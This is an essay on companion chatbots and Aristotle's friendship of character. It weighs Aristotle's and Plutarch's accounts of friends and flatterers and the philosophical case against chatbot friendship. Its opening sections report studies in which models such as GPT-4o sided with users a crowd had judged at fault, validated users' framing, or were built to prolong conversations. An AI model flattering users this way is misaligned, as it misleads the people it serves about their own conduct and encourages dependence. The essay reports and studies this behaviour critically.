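# Flattering AI companions and Aristotle's friendship of character

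## Companion chatbots and Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT the same way. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle held that the best friends love each other for their good character and become better people through each other's company. Philosophers now argue over whether a chatbot could be such a friend, and psychologists have begun to measure how chatbots affect the people who confide in them. Much of the argument concerns the tendency of these systems to agree with their users.

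Some visitors to a park searched for a rubbish bin, found none, and hung their bags of rubbish on a tree branch. One of them asked r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe their own conduct and let strangers judge it, whether this was wrong. The forum's users said it was, because visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the same post to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Its response cleared the writer of blame and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

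Rubbish in a tree is a minor offence, but most of the forum's posts concern trouble between people, and the pattern holds there too. Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and on average the models took the writer's side in 42% of them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models and found a rate of 51%. Both studies compared the models' answers with a crowd's verdict, which probably reflects American norms and doesn't prove guilt. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since appeared. Even so, a friend who took your side in half the cases where the crowd thought you were at fault would not be much help after a quarrel.

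### What companion chatbots are and who uses them

The best-known dedicated companion apps are Luka's Replika and Character.AI; others include PolyBuzz, Chai and Nomi. They let a user talk with a character, ready-made or of the user's own design, who plays a friend, a lover or a figure from fiction. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have no fixed persona, and their makers present them mainly as help with tasks. The distinction between the two is slight. California's 2025 law, *CA SB243*, defines a companion chatbot as any system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature by its commission on technology and science (JCOTS), goes further and finds no meaningful difference, for policy purposes, between an "AI companion" and any other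 chatbot that someone uses for company.

The number of people who use companion chatbots depends heavily on whether one counts downloads, accounts or regular users. Appetizer Mobile (2025) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Appfigures that dedicated apps had been downloaded 220 million times worldwide by July 2025. Lott and Hasselberger's *With Friends Like These* (2025) cites an estimate of 25 million users for Replika alone. Of the 1,000 US adults surveyed in May 2026 for Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% had tried such an app, but only 8% called themselves frequent users.

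Surveys that also count general assistants find larger groups of users. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey, classed 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". This broad definition includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for purposes such as amusement, personal advice or talk about feelings. Within the group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. Pew's surveys asked a narrower question and found that 14% of US adults turn to chatbots for companionship or emotional support (reported by JCOTS). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots. Use is more common among young people elsewhere too. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*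 (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users said their chatbot was not a friend, 31% said it was, and 15% said it was more complicated. More of them agreed that AI cares about their well-being (36%) than called their chatbot a friend. One respondent described arguing with a boyfriend about how often to be intimate, and writing to ChatGPT about it instead of ever raising it with friends: "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning." It is impossible to tell who was right in that argument, and ChatGPT had only one side's account of it.

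The chatbot in these conversations is also a commercial product. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) the company told users it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the winning bid covered the platform, the models and 21 million user accounts.

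### How a chatbot learns to answer

Both sorts of product run on a large language model, a program that continues text. The developer first trains a neural network on a huge amount of human writing. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including one side of a conversation. At this stage it has no consistent tendency to be helpful or polite.

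A second phase of training supplies that. In a widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. The procedure therefore rewards answers that people approve of, which are not always true or good for them. Makers of companion apps may then add scripted material, a voice or an animated figure.

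### Sycophancy and engagement

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts warrant. Researchers first studied it where the facts are easy to check. The popular definition, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), comes from Sharma and colleagues and covers answers that fit the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. For example, a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with a user who writes that Nice is the capital of France, a claim anyone can check in an atlas.

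*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a response as sycophantic when it puts affirming the user ahead of independent judgement or appropriate correction, whether or not it contains a false statement. The definition can therefore cover personal advice, which can't be checked against a reference work. Warmth, politeness, sympathy and sincere agreement do not count as sycophancy by themselves. This exclusion is essential to a discussion of friendship, because good friends are warm and agree about a great deal, and the definition would otherwise class them all as flatterers. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that agreement and praise can also occur separately. For example, a chatbot might reject a user's argument and still call the user brilliant.

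Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, outlook or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong". A chatbot that replies that the user did nothing wrong is telling the user what they hoped to hear. A test that checks only for agreement with the user's stated beliefs would miss this, because the reply contradicts what the user said.

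In their earlier work, Cheng and colleagues tied the idea to the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. A speaker can protect someone's face by affirming them or, less obviously, by not correcting or directing them. For example, a longboarder who had taken some bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o gave strategies for building confidence, while a human adviser questioned the request and replied that fear is a valuable friend. Across about 3,000 personal questions, the models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their answers and offered emotional validation in 76%, compared with 60% and 22% for human advisers.

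Flattery accounts for only part of these large gaps. Someone in distress may deserve more sympathy than strangers on the internet usually give, and counting sympathetic phrases doesn't show how much of the sympathy is excessive. The forum posts are better evidence of flattery because the crowd had identified a fault that an honest adviser might be expected to mention.

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product so that people use it longer or return more often. It differs from sycophancy, though the two often occur together. JCOTS includes prolonging conversations and making them hard to break off among the design features it associates with emotional risk. A chatbot could do both without praising its users, for example by ending every message with a question. It could also flatter them even if nobody had tried to increase the time they spent on it. In the Elon survey,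 35% of users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said it at times wants to keep them talking.

### Aristotle's three kinds

Aristotle gave two of the ten books of his *Nicomachean Ethics* to friendship. His word for it, *philia*, is broader than the English one. Trujillo explains in *Aristotle on Friendship* that it covers family members, lovers, fellow citizens, and even patrons and clients, which is why Aristotle counts business partners as friends of a sort.

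In Book VIII, chapter 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people love what is useful, pleasant or good. Any of these can draw two people together, but their bond must meet further conditions to count as friendship. A man may be fond of wine, but he is not its friend, because wine cannot love him back and it would be absurd to wish it well. At most he wants it to keep so that he can drink it. Friends must wish each other good, and each must know that the other does. Two strangers who thought kindly of each other without knowing the feeling was returned would have goodwill but not friendship. Later writers call this requirement mutuality.

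In a friendship of utility, each person values the other for some benefit, as when colleagues get on well because they need each other's work. In a friendship of pleasure, each enjoys the other's company, as people do who play games together or share a sense of humour. Neither is bad, but Aristotle thought both were weak because the friends care about the benefit or the fun, and about each other only as its source. Needs and tastes change, and when the benefit or the fun stops, the friendship loses its basis. He thought the young were especially prone to friendships of pleasure, and quick to begin and end them, because they live by feeling and their pleasures change as they grow up.

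In character friendship, which translators also call perfect or virtuous friendship, two good people love each other for their goodness, and each wishes the other well for the other's own sake. They are also useful and pleasant to each other, but the friendship does not depend on this. It lasts as long as they stay good, and Aristotle considered good character durable. He also expected these friends to correct each other.

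Such friendships are rare because good people are rare and because the friendships take time to form. Aristotle cites a proverb that people cannot know each other until they have eaten a good deal of salt together, and adds, in the translation Trujillo quotes, that "what is quick to arise is wish for friendship, not friendship". Each friend has to find the other worth loving and come to trust that judgment, which requires sharing a life, including its hard times. For the same reason, nobody can have many friends of this kind at once.

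| Kind | What each loves in the other | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | A benefit the other provides | When the benefit stops or the need passes |
| Pleasure | Enjoyment of the other's company | When tastes or circumstances change |
| Character | The other's good character | Only if one of them ceases to be good |

Arnet (2025), in *Can an AI Be Your Friend?*, gives the natural first answer: a chatbot can supply some of the functions of friendship because it is useful and people enjoy it, but it cannot be a friend of the highest kind because it cannot care about anyone's well-being. Read strictly, though, Aristotle makes mutual goodwill a condition of all three kinds, so a chatbot that wishes nobody well would not qualify for any of them, just as wine does not. Scholars dispute how much goodwill the two lesser kinds require. Trujillo contrasts John Cooper, who finds some concern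 for the other's sake in every kind, with Kenneth Alpern, who does not, and thinks Aristotle himself close to incoherent on the point.

### Two questions and three positions

Arnet's answer conflates whether an AI can be a character friend with whether it can do what a character friend does, particularly tell a user an unwelcome truth that helps the user become better. Doing what a friend does would not by itself make an AI a friend. A strict teacher or a candid stranger may correct someone's faults very effectively without being a friend. And even if an AI cannot be a character friend, whether it can tell users such truths is a separate question, and largely one of fact.

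Whether an AI can be a friend and whether it can do a friend's work are questions that need different evidence. The first depends on what friendship requires (perhaps care that runs both ways, or a life in common) and on what sort of thing an AI is. A survey of satisfied users could not settle it. One Elon respondent noticed the difference between care and the feeling of it, remarking that AI does not care but is "good at making me feel like it does". The second question depends on how the AI behaves when the user is wrong and on what happens to the user afterwards. Experiments can provide direct evidence on this, and the 42% and 51% figures are discouraging early results.

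Philosophers have taken three main positions:

- A chatbot cannot be a friend, because it lacks something that friendship requires, such as the ability to care or, as Lott and Hasselberger argue, a good of its own that a friend could care about.
- A chatbot can be a friend, either fully, if it behaves as a friend does, or to some degree, since human friendships also fall short of the ideal.
- A chatbot is not a friend but can do part of a friend's work, honest correction included, if its makers build it for that.

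## How friends of character improve each other, and what flatterers do instead

Aristotle's remarks on how character friends make each other better are scattered through his two books on friendship. He thought that friends keep each other from error, help when one of them slips, can see their own lives better by looking at each other's, and take on each other's traits when they spend their days together. Honest criticism is the part of a friend's role most in doubt with chatbots, but it has a smaller place in Aristotle's account than modern readers tend to expect.

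### Keeping a friend from going wrong

Aristotle writes at the start of Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would choose to live without friends. He says friends keep the young from error, look after the old, and encourage people in their prime to act nobly. He quotes a phrase from Homer, "two going together", and explains that people with friends are better able to understand and to act. He is collecting common opinions here before he begins his own inquiry, and he doesn't explain how friends keep the young from error. An older friend might warn a young man off a bad scheme, set him an example, or take up the evenings he would otherwise have spent on the scheme.

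Later in Book VIII, Aristotle says that good people are steady in themselves and therefore steady towards each other. They neither ask for degrading services nor provide them, and they don't let their friends go wrong. Not letting a friend go wrong takes more than refusing to help him do it. If a friend asked to borrow a car for a burglary, Aristotle would expect a good person to refuse and also to try to stop the burglary.

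In Book IX, Aristotle considers someone whose friend seemed good but has turned out bad. He can't go on loving the friend as before, because people can love only what is good, and he shouldn't become like what is bad. But he need not end the friendship at once. If the friend can still reform, he should help him do so. Aristotle thinks that helping with a friend's character is better, and more characteristic of friendship, than helping with his property. One should give up a friend only when he is past saving. Aristotle finds nothing strange in that, since the friend is no longer the man one befriended.

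Aristotle gives no method for rescuing a friend. It could consist of argument, reproach, patience or good company. He also sets a limit to it in the same chapter, where he asks what happens when one friend stays as he was and the other becomes far better. His example is two childhood friends, one of whom grows up while the other keeps the mind of a child. They no longer enjoy or approve of the same things, so they can't share a life, and the friendship ends. The better one should make some allowance for old times, but Aristotle doesn't ask him to stay on as a teacher. Rescue, then, restores a rough equality that the two friends once had. An arrangement in which one party permanently guides the other would be something else, however much good it did.

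### The friend as a second self

Aristotle's best-known argument about friends and self-knowledge, in Book IX, chapter 9, explains why a supremely happy person, who already has everything good, would still need friends. Happiness, he says, is an activity and not a possession. A good person enjoys good actions, and also enjoys what is his own. But people can observe their neighbours better than themselves, and their neighbours' actions better than their own. A good friend is "another self", so his actions are good and, in a way, one's own, and one can observe them.

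Aristotle adds two plainer reasons. Any activity is easier to sustain with others than alone, and the company of good people provides "a certain training in virtue", an idea he credits to the poet Theognis.

The brief remark about observing others better than ourselves has a fuller version in the *Magna Moralia* (II.15), a work attributed to Aristotle that one of his followers may well have written. *On Being Known* (Longworth, 2014) quotes the passage at length. According to the passage, self-knowledge is pleasant but very hard to get. The proof it offers is that we blame other people for things we do ourselves without noticing, because partiality or passion blinds us. We can come to know ourselves by looking at a friend, just as we see our own face by looking in a mirror.

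Comparing a friend to a mirror is odd, because when I look at a friend I see his face, not mine. The scholar John Cooper tried in a 1980 essay to explain how looking at him could tell me about myself. Cooper starts from people's familiar tendency to miss faults in themselves that they would spot in others, and to credit themselves with virtues they lack. Even someone with no faults, who judges himself correctly, can't be sure that he isn't deceiving himself, so he doesn't really know what he is like. But character friends are alike, and each of them senses the likeness. Because my friend is also a separate person, I can study him with some detachment, find out what he is like, and conclude that I am like that too.

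Suppose two friends both consider themselves generous. One notices that the other makes a show of paying for dinner but never gives when nobody will hear of it, and he sees vanity in this. If the two are as alike as he has always felt, he has learned that he too pays for dinner out of vanity.

Cooper himself saw two weaknesses in the argument. People who are biased in their own favour are probably also biased in favour of their close friends, and may overlook the same faults in both. The argument also relies heavily on a feeling of kinship that could be mistaken. The Cardiff University blog post *Have we lost the idea of a critical friend?* (2020) raises another doubt. Aristotle held that good character takes different forms in people of different temperaments and circumstances, so my friend's traits are an uncertain guide to mine.

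Longworth's deeper objection is that the argument is circular. My conclusions about myself can be no more reliable than my sense that my friend and I are alike. If I know that we are alike, I must already know something about my own character, because nobody can tell that two things are alike while knowing only one of them. But Cooper began by denying that I can know this by myself. If I don't know that we are alike, then what I infer from the likeness isn't knowledge either. The man at dinner can apply the verdict to himself only if he already has some reason to think that his generosity is like his friend's.

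One way out of the circle is to set likeness aside and treat the friend as a mirror only in the sense that he knows my character and tells me about it. This is closer to what most people now mean by an honest friend. Longworth considers it and finds that it doesn't fully escape the circle. I have to judge whether my friend is right about me, and my confidence in that judgement is itself a self-assessment, which I was supposed to be unreliable at. To be worth listening to, my friend must also be able to tell his sound opinions from his poor ones, and he is no better placed to assess himself than I am.

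Longworth convincingly objects to the very strong claim that nobody can know their own character without a friend, but he allows that friends can help in more modest ways. They can confirm an opinion of ourselves that we already had good grounds for, and they can point out particular matters in which we are more or less reliable than we thought. That seems to be enough for ordinary purposes. A friend can tell us that we interrupt people without being the source of all our self-knowledge. But we still need enough judgement of our own to tell fair criticism from unfair, and a friend's candour can't replace that judgement.

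Scholars also disagree about whether Aristotle had anything like a mirror in mind. Kim (2021) stays fairly close to Cooper and argues that the happy person needs friends for a kind of self-contemplation she can't manage alone. Zena Hitz, in *Aristotle on Self-Knowledge and Friendship* (2011), stresses collaboration, in which friends do good things together and each becomes part of the other's activity. Biss, in *Aristotle on Friendship and Self-Knowledge* (2009), treats the other self as a partner in moral perception. Such friends see situations in broadly the same moral terms and come to know themselves by dealing with those situations together.

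Biss limits her claims to adults who already have good character, and she warns against confusing knowing that one is good with becoming good. Many popular accounts of the second self ignore this distinction. The man in Book IX, chapter 9 is already good and happy, and when he looks at his friend he sees worthy actions. Faults come up only in the *Magna Moralia*, which Aristotle may not have written. So the second self is weaker evidence than it first appears that friends exist to correct each other.

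### Living together

Aristotle gives better evidence at the end of his discussion of friendship, in Book IX, chapter 12. He says that friends want above all to live together, and that they spend their days together on whatever they love most. Some drink or play dice, others exercise and hunt, and others study philosophy. He explained a little earlier that living together, for human beings, means sharing in discussion and thought, not merely feeding in the same place as cattle do.

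Aristotle says that bad people join in bad pursuits and become worse by growing like each other. Good people become better through what they do together and by "improving each other", in W. D. Ross's translation, and each takes from the other "the mould of the characteristics they approve". The Greek verb that Ross translates as "improving" means to set straight, and could equally well be translated as "correcting". Correction is therefore part of Aristotle's account, but it rests on that one word in a passage mostly about imitation and shared pursuits.

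People also imitate selectively, copying what they approve of, so a friend's influence depends on their standards as well as the friend's character. This is why Aristotle can use imitation to explain both how good friends improve and how bad friends deteriorate.

### How little Aristotle says about confrontation

Several of Aristotle's remarks bear on telling a friend something he doesn't want to hear. He says that good people don't let their friends go wrong, that one should try to save a friend who can still reform, and that good friends correct each other. He also says, in Book IX, chapter 2, that one should allow comrades and brothers freedom of speech (*parrhesia*). Later writers on friendship used that word for telling a friend an unwelcome truth for the friend's good, but Aristotle mentions it in passing, next to the sharing of possessions, in a list of what one owes to different sorts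 of people.

Aristotle says little more about how friends correct each other. He never describes one friend confronting another, and he gives no advice on when or how to do it. When he discusses what a friend says to us, in chapter 11, he is writing about comfort. A tactful friend consoles us well because he knows our character and what pleases or pains us. That knowledge would also help a friend criticize us, but Aristotle doesn't say so. Trujillo refers to this chapter when he writes that virtuous friends sometimes speak hard truths. That is a fair extension of Aristotle's view, but it isn't in the chapter.

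Aristotle's fullest account of well-judged disapproval is in Book IV, chapter 6, which concerns social life in general rather than friendship. He describes a good quality, unnamed in Greek, that lies between praising everything and quarrelling with everything. Someone with this quality generally tries to give pleasure and avoid giving pain. But he refuses to go along with another person's plan if it would bring great disgrace or injury and opposing it would cause only a little pain. He will cause small pains for the sake of a great pleasure later.

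Aristotle says such a person is very much what we call a good friend, except that he need not feel affection for the people he deals with. He behaves this way because of his character, toward strangers as well as intimates, though not in the same manner, since we owe different care to each. Aristotle evidently thought that sound disapproval could come from someone who doesn't love you, which matters a good deal to whether something that isn't a friend could do what a friend does.

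Modern accounts often make Aristotle sound more confrontational than he is. Cardiff University's post calls the critical friend "paramount" in his theory and describes the true friend as a challenger as well as a supporter, since friendship without challenge would decline into mutual admiration. In support, it quotes a remark that true friends give and receive criticism graciously, but the remark is by Cicero, who wrote some three centuries after Aristotle. The reading isn't wrong, because someone who wants his friend to be good will sometimes have to criticize him. But most of the detail about honest challenge comes from later writers, above all Plutarch, who came to the subject by writing about flatterers.

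### Aristotle's flatterer

Aristotle had already distinguished two kinds of people who are too pleasant. The obsequious person, as he describes him in Book IV, praises everything, opposes nothing, and thinks it his duty to give no pain to anyone he meets. He wants nothing more out of it. The flatterer makes himself just as agreeable, but he does it to get money or the things that money buys. At dinner the two might be indistinguishable, since they differ only in motive. (Whether a chatbot resembles either of them depends partly on whether its maker's profits count as a motive.)

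Aristotle says in Book VIII that flattery works because most people want to be loved more than they want to love, since being loved feels much like being honoured. The flatterer is a friend of lower standing, or pretends to be one, who seems to love more than he is loved. On this account, he appeals to people both by complimenting them and by letting them feel valued without having to give as much back.

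In the same chapter Aristotle describes people who want honour from those who are good and who know them. They hope to confirm their own opinion of themselves, and they believe they are good because such judges say so. Such praise is only as good as evidence as the judge who gives it. A flatterer's praise may feel exactly the same, but it gives them no information, because he would have praised anything.

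In Book X, Aristotle says that a friend spends time with us with a view to the good, and a flatterer with a view to our pleasure. If pleasure were the good, it would be hard to see why anyone reproaches the flatterer, who supplies it. He concludes that either pleasure is not the good or pleasures differ in kind. He adds that nobody would choose to keep the mind of a child for life, however much he enjoyed the things that children enjoy. So asking people how much they like someone's company can't establish whether that person is a friend or a flatterer.

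Aristotle describes the flatterer in two slightly different ways. In Book IV the flatterer seeks gain, while in Book X he aims to please, as does the obsequious person, who gains nothing. Aristotle may have been speaking loosely, or he may have assumed that a flatterer pleases people for profit. Either way, the motive affects how much we blame the flatterer more than how much harm he does. If all of a man's friends praise his bad novel, he doesn't learn from them that it is bad, even if they praise it out of kindness.

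In Book IX, chapter 3, Aristotle considers who is to blame when a man wrongly believes that someone loves him for his character. If the other person did nothing to suggest it, the man has only himself to blame. If the other person pretended, the man has a just complaint, and a stronger one than he would have against a counterfeiter of coins, because the fraud concerns something more valuable than money.

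### Plutarch's tests

Some four centuries after Aristotle, the Greek essayist and biographer Plutarch wrote an essay called *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend"), which Frank Cole Babbitt translated in 1927. Plutarch writes that praising a field doesn't make it any worse, but false praise puffs a man up and ruins him.

Plutarch repeats an observation by the philosopher Carneades that the sons of kings and rich men learn nothing properly except how to ride. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse doesn't know who is a prince, and it throws anyone who can't ride. The horse doesn't care about the rider's good, but it corrects him because it has no reason to please him. The prince can learn from a fall that he rides badly, but not what to change.

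Plutarch's first test is which part of the soul a companion encourages. Like many Greek philosophers, he divides the soul into a reasoning side and an emotional, irrational side. A friend speaks for reason, while a flatterer speaks for whatever passion is strongest. "Are you angry?" the flatterer says. "Punish then." He also tells you to buy what you want, proposes running away when you are afraid, and encourages you to believe your suspicions.

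But strong emotion disables the judgement one would need to notice this, so Plutarch recommends watching how the companion behaves in small matters, where he will do the same thing. A man who has eaten and drunk too much wonders whether to skip the baths and his next meal. A friend advises caution, while the flatterer drags him to the baths and urges him to order some new dish. Another man has promised a friend money and wants to back out, but he is ashamed to. The flatterer relieves his shame by reminding him how many expenses he has. The man who promised money is much like the chatbot user in Cheng and colleagues' example, who suspects that he did something wrong and hopes to hear that he didn't.

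Even in small matters, the test works only for people who know themselves fairly well. Plutarch says we will recognise the flatterer if we are aware of our own greed, shamelessness and cowardice. But a man who mistakes his meanness for prudence will think the flatterer is giving him sensible financial advice. This is a practical example of Longworth's circle, because the people who most need an honest friend are the least able to recognise one.

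Plutarch also looks at how a companion offers help. Friends can pass each other with a glance and a smile, without fussing about formalities. The flatterer runs up to greet you from a distance, and if you greet him first he apologises with oaths. He leaves nobody else room to do you a good turn, and he is miserable if you have no orders for him. This is a rather weak test, because some people are simply attentive, and Plutarch soon turns to a better one, which is the kind of help each person offers. A friend will take on danger and expense but will try to talk you out of anything shameful. The flatterer makes excuses when a task is hard but is always willing to help with a shameful one. Plutarch quotes the Athenian statesman Phocion, who told the Macedonian ruler Antipater that he could not be both his friend and his flatterer.

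Plutarch thought the greatest difference between a friend and a flatterer was how they treat your other friends. A real friend is glad for you to have many, but a flatterer tries to keep them away because he would suffer by comparison. Plutarch likens him to an artist who painted some roosters badly and told his servant to chase real ones away from the canvas.

Frankness is the subtlest test for telling a friend from a flatterer, because a skilled flatterer mixes a little blame into his praise. Plutarch compares this sham frankness to the hollow club an actor carries when he plays Heracles. The flatterer makes a show of being hard on other people, such as his own servants and relatives, to gain a reputation for severity. With the man he is flattering, he criticises only trifles. He will lecture him about a badly placed piece of furniture, a neglected haircut or a dog that needs better care,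 but say nothing when the man neglects his children, insults his wife and squanders his money.

If you show a flatterer a wretched piece of writing, he complains that the paper is rough. One of the Ptolemies, the kings of Egypt, liked to think of himself as a scholar, so his courtiers would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word or a line of verse, but none of them objected to his cruelty. Plutarch compares such flatterers to someone who uses a surgeon's lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient with tumours.

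This is probably Plutarch's most useful observation, because it changes what counts as evidence of honesty. An observer who only counted disagreements would have rated Ptolemy's courtiers very frank. Judging frankness also requires checking whether the criticism addresses the faults that matter, which takes an independent idea of what those faults are.

Plutarch thinks frankness takes good manners and a sense of timing, not harshness. Real frankness addresses errors a person is actually making, and like honey on a sore, it stings and cleans at the same time. He complains that few people have the courage to be frank, and that many who do are bad at it because they mistake abuse for honesty. Blame at the wrong moment causes pain without doing any good, and it drives people back to the flatterers, who at least don't hurt them.

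### Friends who lead each other astray

Aristotle and Plutarch assume that a real friend wants you to be good, but the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett deny that close friendship requires this. In their view, close friends are distinctively open to taking direction from each other and to accepting each other's view of them. Someone with no interest in ballet goes because a friend loves it, and ends up loving it too. Someone whose friends treat his stubbornness as a charming quirk may begin to play up to it. People often change each other in this way, and nothing ensures that the change is for the better.

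Cocking and Kennett's best-known example, in "Friendship and Moral Danger" (2000), comes from the film *Death in Brunswick*. In Trujillo's retelling, your best friend calls late at night and says it is an emergency. When you arrive, she tells you that she has murdered someone and asks you to help hide the body. An Aristotelian friend would presumably urge her to go to the authorities. But philosophers who side with Cocking and Kennett reply that we value friends for qualities such as loyalty and shared interests, which are separate from obedience to moral rules. On this view, helping her would be a moral failure but not a failure of friendship, and it might even be a sign that the friendship is real.

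Aristotelians answer that good friends have to be good people, and Trujillo cites Alexis Elder's "Why Bad People Can't Be Good Friends" (2013) for this position. Friends of the best kind share values, help each other towards excellence and hold each other to account. On this view, your friend changed the friendship for the worse when she asked for help with the body, and she is no longer a good friend. The reply fits Aristotle's text, in which good people neither ask for degrading services nor provide them. It doesn't require friends to be flawless. Trujillo notes that in the *Rhetoric* Aristotle lets friends confide their weaknesses and do things in front of each other that would be improper in public.

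The reply succeeds in defending Aristotle's ideal, but largely by definition. If only good people who hold each other to account can be character friends, then character friends will not bury bodies together. Most people's closest friendships don't meet that standard, and Cocking and Kennett seem right about those. Aristotle could even agree with them about the mechanism, since he too thought friends grow alike and bad ones grow worse together.

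The friend with the shovel isn't a flatterer, since he gains nothing and risks prison, and he may care about her very much. Yet he does her character no good. So sincere devotion, like flattery, can fail to improve a friend if it comes without good judgement or the nerve to refuse.

### What the role requires

Anyone who is to correct another person as a character friend would needs the following:

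- Knowledge of the person. The friend in Book IX knows our character and what pleases or pains us, and Plutarch's frank friend can tell a serious fault from a trifling one.
- Good judgement about how to live and about when to speak. Without it, a friend's influence is as likely to do harm as good.
- Willingness to displease, including over the faults that the person would least like to discuss.
- Concern for the person's good, as opposed to their pleasure or one's own advantage. Aristotle's agreeable acquaintance in Book IV suggests that some sound disapproval is possible without affection, so this may be more essential to being a friend than to doing a friend's work.
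- Standing that makes the criticism count. People take correction, like praise, more seriously from someone whom they have reason to think good and who knows them well.

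## The view that a chatbot cannot be a friend

Most philosophers who deny that a chatbot can be a friend argue that it does not care about the user, that the user cannot care about it as a friend would, and that it has no character for anyone to love. These arguments do not depend on flattery, so they would also apply to a chatbot that corrected its users tactfully and was always right. The argument from character applies only to Aristotle's highest kind of friendship, while the other two, if they work, rule out friendship more generally. All three depend heavily on whether the chatbot feels or wants anything.

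### The chatbot does not care about the user

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, has long written about people's attachments to machines. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she says that if you turn away from a chatbot to make dinner or attempt suicide, "it's all the same to them". Chatbots have no bodies, have not lived a human life, and don't fear illness or death. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, Turkle and Pataranutaporn call a chatbot's emotion a performance of emotion. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), a review of Turkle's book of the same name, quotes her view that a program deceives whenever it says "I".

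Developers train many chatbots to respond to talk of suicide quite differently from talk of dinner, so Turkle's remark about suicide is wrong as a description of how they behave. Her point is that a chatbot can respond differently without caring which of the two happens, just as a smoke alarm responds to a fire without caring about the house.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes a similar argument about robots. According to Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?*, he thinks friendly behaviour is not enough for friendship, because people care about what others think, and robots have no emotions. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, he and Lily Frank consider what mutual love is usually taken to involve: a good match, a steadfast commitment, and valuing each other as particular individuals. The last of these looks especially hard for a companion app. It may store the name of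 a user's sister and ask after her, but it would show the same warmth to any other user.

Critics do not agree on exactly what is missing. Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* lists consciousness, personhood, sentiment, intention and the capacity to bestow meaning as candidates. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, a guest post on the philosophy blog The Splintered Mind, avoids having to choose by starting from friendship. She proposes a minimum that she expects most philosophers to accept, and calls it the caring constraint. Two individuals can be friends only if:

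- each cares about the other, for the other's sake (the "caring about" condition), and
- this caring disposes each of them to provide care for the other, for the other's sake (the "caregiving disposition" condition).

Helton grants that a chatbot can arguably provide care, since someone comforted by its reassuring words has benefited. But in her view the chatbot does not care about the person, because it has no consciousness, no passions and no rich set of values. It therefore fails the first condition even if it partly meets the second. Users' reports of being comforted are consistent with her view.

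John Danaher, the best-known defender of robot friendship, replies that we also judge our human friends by their conduct, without inspecting their inner lives. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, answers that he has confused evidence for friendship with friendship itself. In her example, Ala and Pia share interests, call each other friends and behave accordingly, but Ala acts this way only because Pia's social status protects his own. His behaviour is good evidence of friendship, but it misleads Pia, because he is at best a worse friend than he would be if he cared about her.

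Klingsheim adds that friendly behaviour is weaker evidence of friendly attitudes in a chatbot than in a human. Humans can have such attitudes, and when they are pretending, it usually shows eventually. A chatbot, she argues, behaves in a friendly way without having these attitudes, so its behaviour does not indicate them. This assumes that current systems have no attitudes at all, which a defender of AI friendship would dispute. But she doesn't need that assumption. Training on human writing, much of it affectionate, and then on people's preferences would produce caring language whether or not anything in the system cared, so the language can't show which is the case. This version of the argument supports doubt about whether chatbots care, which is less than Turkle and Helton claim.

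### The user cannot be a friend to the chatbot

Some defenders of friendship with robots concede that the affection is one-way. The roboticist Kate Darling compares these friendships to our relationships with pets, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker calls them "e-friendship". Objecting that the robot doesn't care back does little to refute them, so Lott and Hasselberger ask instead whether a person can be a friend to a chatbot.

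Their argument relies on the idea of a good of one's own, meaning interests that belong to a being itself and do not derive from its usefulness to others. It can be set out as follows:

1. A friend cares about a friend's good for the friend's own sake, and not merely as a means to something else.
2. It makes sense to care about a thing's good in this way only if the thing has a good of its own.
3. A tool has no good of its own, because human purposes determine what counts as its working well.
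4. A chatbot is a tool, and so is the persona it presents.
5. So a chatbot has no good of its own, and nobody who understands what it is can care about it for its own sake.
6. Friendship requires each party to be a friend to the other, so a person and a chatbot cannot be friends.

To support the first step, Lott and Hasselberger describe a heartless vet. He gives animals excellent treatment, but only for the fee, and he would just as readily kill them if that paid better. If you discovered that a friend saw you the way the vet sees his patients, you would stop thinking of her as a friend, however much she had done for you.

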